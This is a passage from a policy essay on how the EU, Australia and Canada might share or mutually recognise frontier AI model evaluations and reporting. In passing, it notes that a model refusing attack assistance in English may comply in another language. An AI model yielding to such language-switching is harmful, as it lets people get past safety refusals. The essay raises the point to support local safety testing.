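International agreements are slow, and AI develops quickly. According to Berliner Zeitung, UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons have produced no treaty after more than a decade, and governments extended them to 2028 shortly before the Barbados summit. A treaty on frontier models could take as long. This is a strong reason not to wait for a treaty, but a much weaker objection to a shared test or reporting form, which institutes could agree on within months.

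The absence of the United States and China is more serious. An agreement among the other countries cannot stop a training run in either one, and there is no evidence that either government has promised to support the UN framework. But the US Treasury secretary took part in Macron's meeting, and the UN expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts at the Barbados summit. Countries that buy American models can also set conditions for their sale, even if the United States never signs an agreement.

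The third objection is that governments negotiate new statements while leaving existing law unused. AlgorithmWatch made this point about the September Call. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre on law and technology at the University of Ottawa, made a similar point about Canada. He told Global News that he had nothing against the content of the Paris Call, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Canada, for example, has signed both declarations and proposed an international board, yet it has the weakest rules for frontier developers of the three systems.

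The objection applies less to the EU, which has begun to use its law, and to Australia, which is preparing one. For them, international work is worthwhile if it makes enforcement easier, for instance by giving their regulators access to tests they could not run themselves.

### One set of documents for two regulators

Guterres called for comparable assessments and common terminology rather than the same rules in every country, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, also stressed after the Paris meeting that states could supervise models in different ways. If they did, a developer would want to know how much of its work for one regulator it could reuse for another.

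For the EU and Australia, the answer is probably most of it, though this depends on the wording of the Australian bill.

| Work done for the EU | Could the developer reuse it in Australia? | What might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security framework | Yes, largely | Australia plans to require publication |
| Risk analysis and test results | Yes, largely | Australia has not yet listed the risks |
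| Outside evaluation | Only if Australia accepts the evaluator | Australia wants its own institute to test |
| Security controls | Yes, largely | Australia would cover development even if the model never reaches the EU |
| Incident report | The facts, but not the decision whether to report | Australia's planned definition is broader |

A developer could therefore keep one main file that follows the stricter rule on each point, with a short annex for each country. Some tests would still have to be local, because a model that refuses to help with an attack when asked in English may help when asked in another language, and only Australian officials can say which of their government's systems a test should imitate.

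Reusing documents in this way needs no agreement between governments. Mutual recognition goes further, because each regulator promises to accept the other's assessment without repeating it. The EU has had such agreements for certain products with Australia and Canada since the late 1990s. Each side keeps its own rules but trusts the other's laboratories to apply them, so an approved laboratory in Sydney can check some goods against EU rules before they are shipped, and a European laboratory can do the same for Australian rules.

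Mutual recognition works for goods such as electrical equipment because a product either meets detailed standards or fails them. Regulators have no agreed standard for when a frontier model is safe enough, so they could at first recognise only each other's test results, and each would decide for itself whether the remaining risk was acceptable. They would have to agree on how long a test lasts, which tools the model gets and whether testers use a version without the usual safeguards. They would also have to identify the exact version tested, because a developer can change a model after the test.

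Each regulator would need to trust the other's evaluators too. The EU might ask whether an Australian institute inside the industry department is independent enough. It could ask the same about Canada's institute, which might have to test Cohere, a developer in which the Canadian government plans to invest C$1.6 billion. An agreement could address this by requiring evaluators to disclose their funding and letting either side repeat a test it doubted.

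The law also restricts the sharing of confidential results. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators if an arrangement with their country protects it adequately. Australian law would have to provide that protection. Until then, the developer could send the same Model Report to both regulators, but they would need to compare their copies to know whether they were identical.

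The EU and Canada can already discuss these questions in their joint Digital Partnership Council. Solomon and Commission vice-president Virkkunen chaired its first meeting in Montréal in December 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting* (2025). But Canada has no duties for frontier developers that a European assessment could satisfy, so for now recognition could only mean the EU accepting tests by the Canadian institute. In return, Canada could ask for access to the European results.
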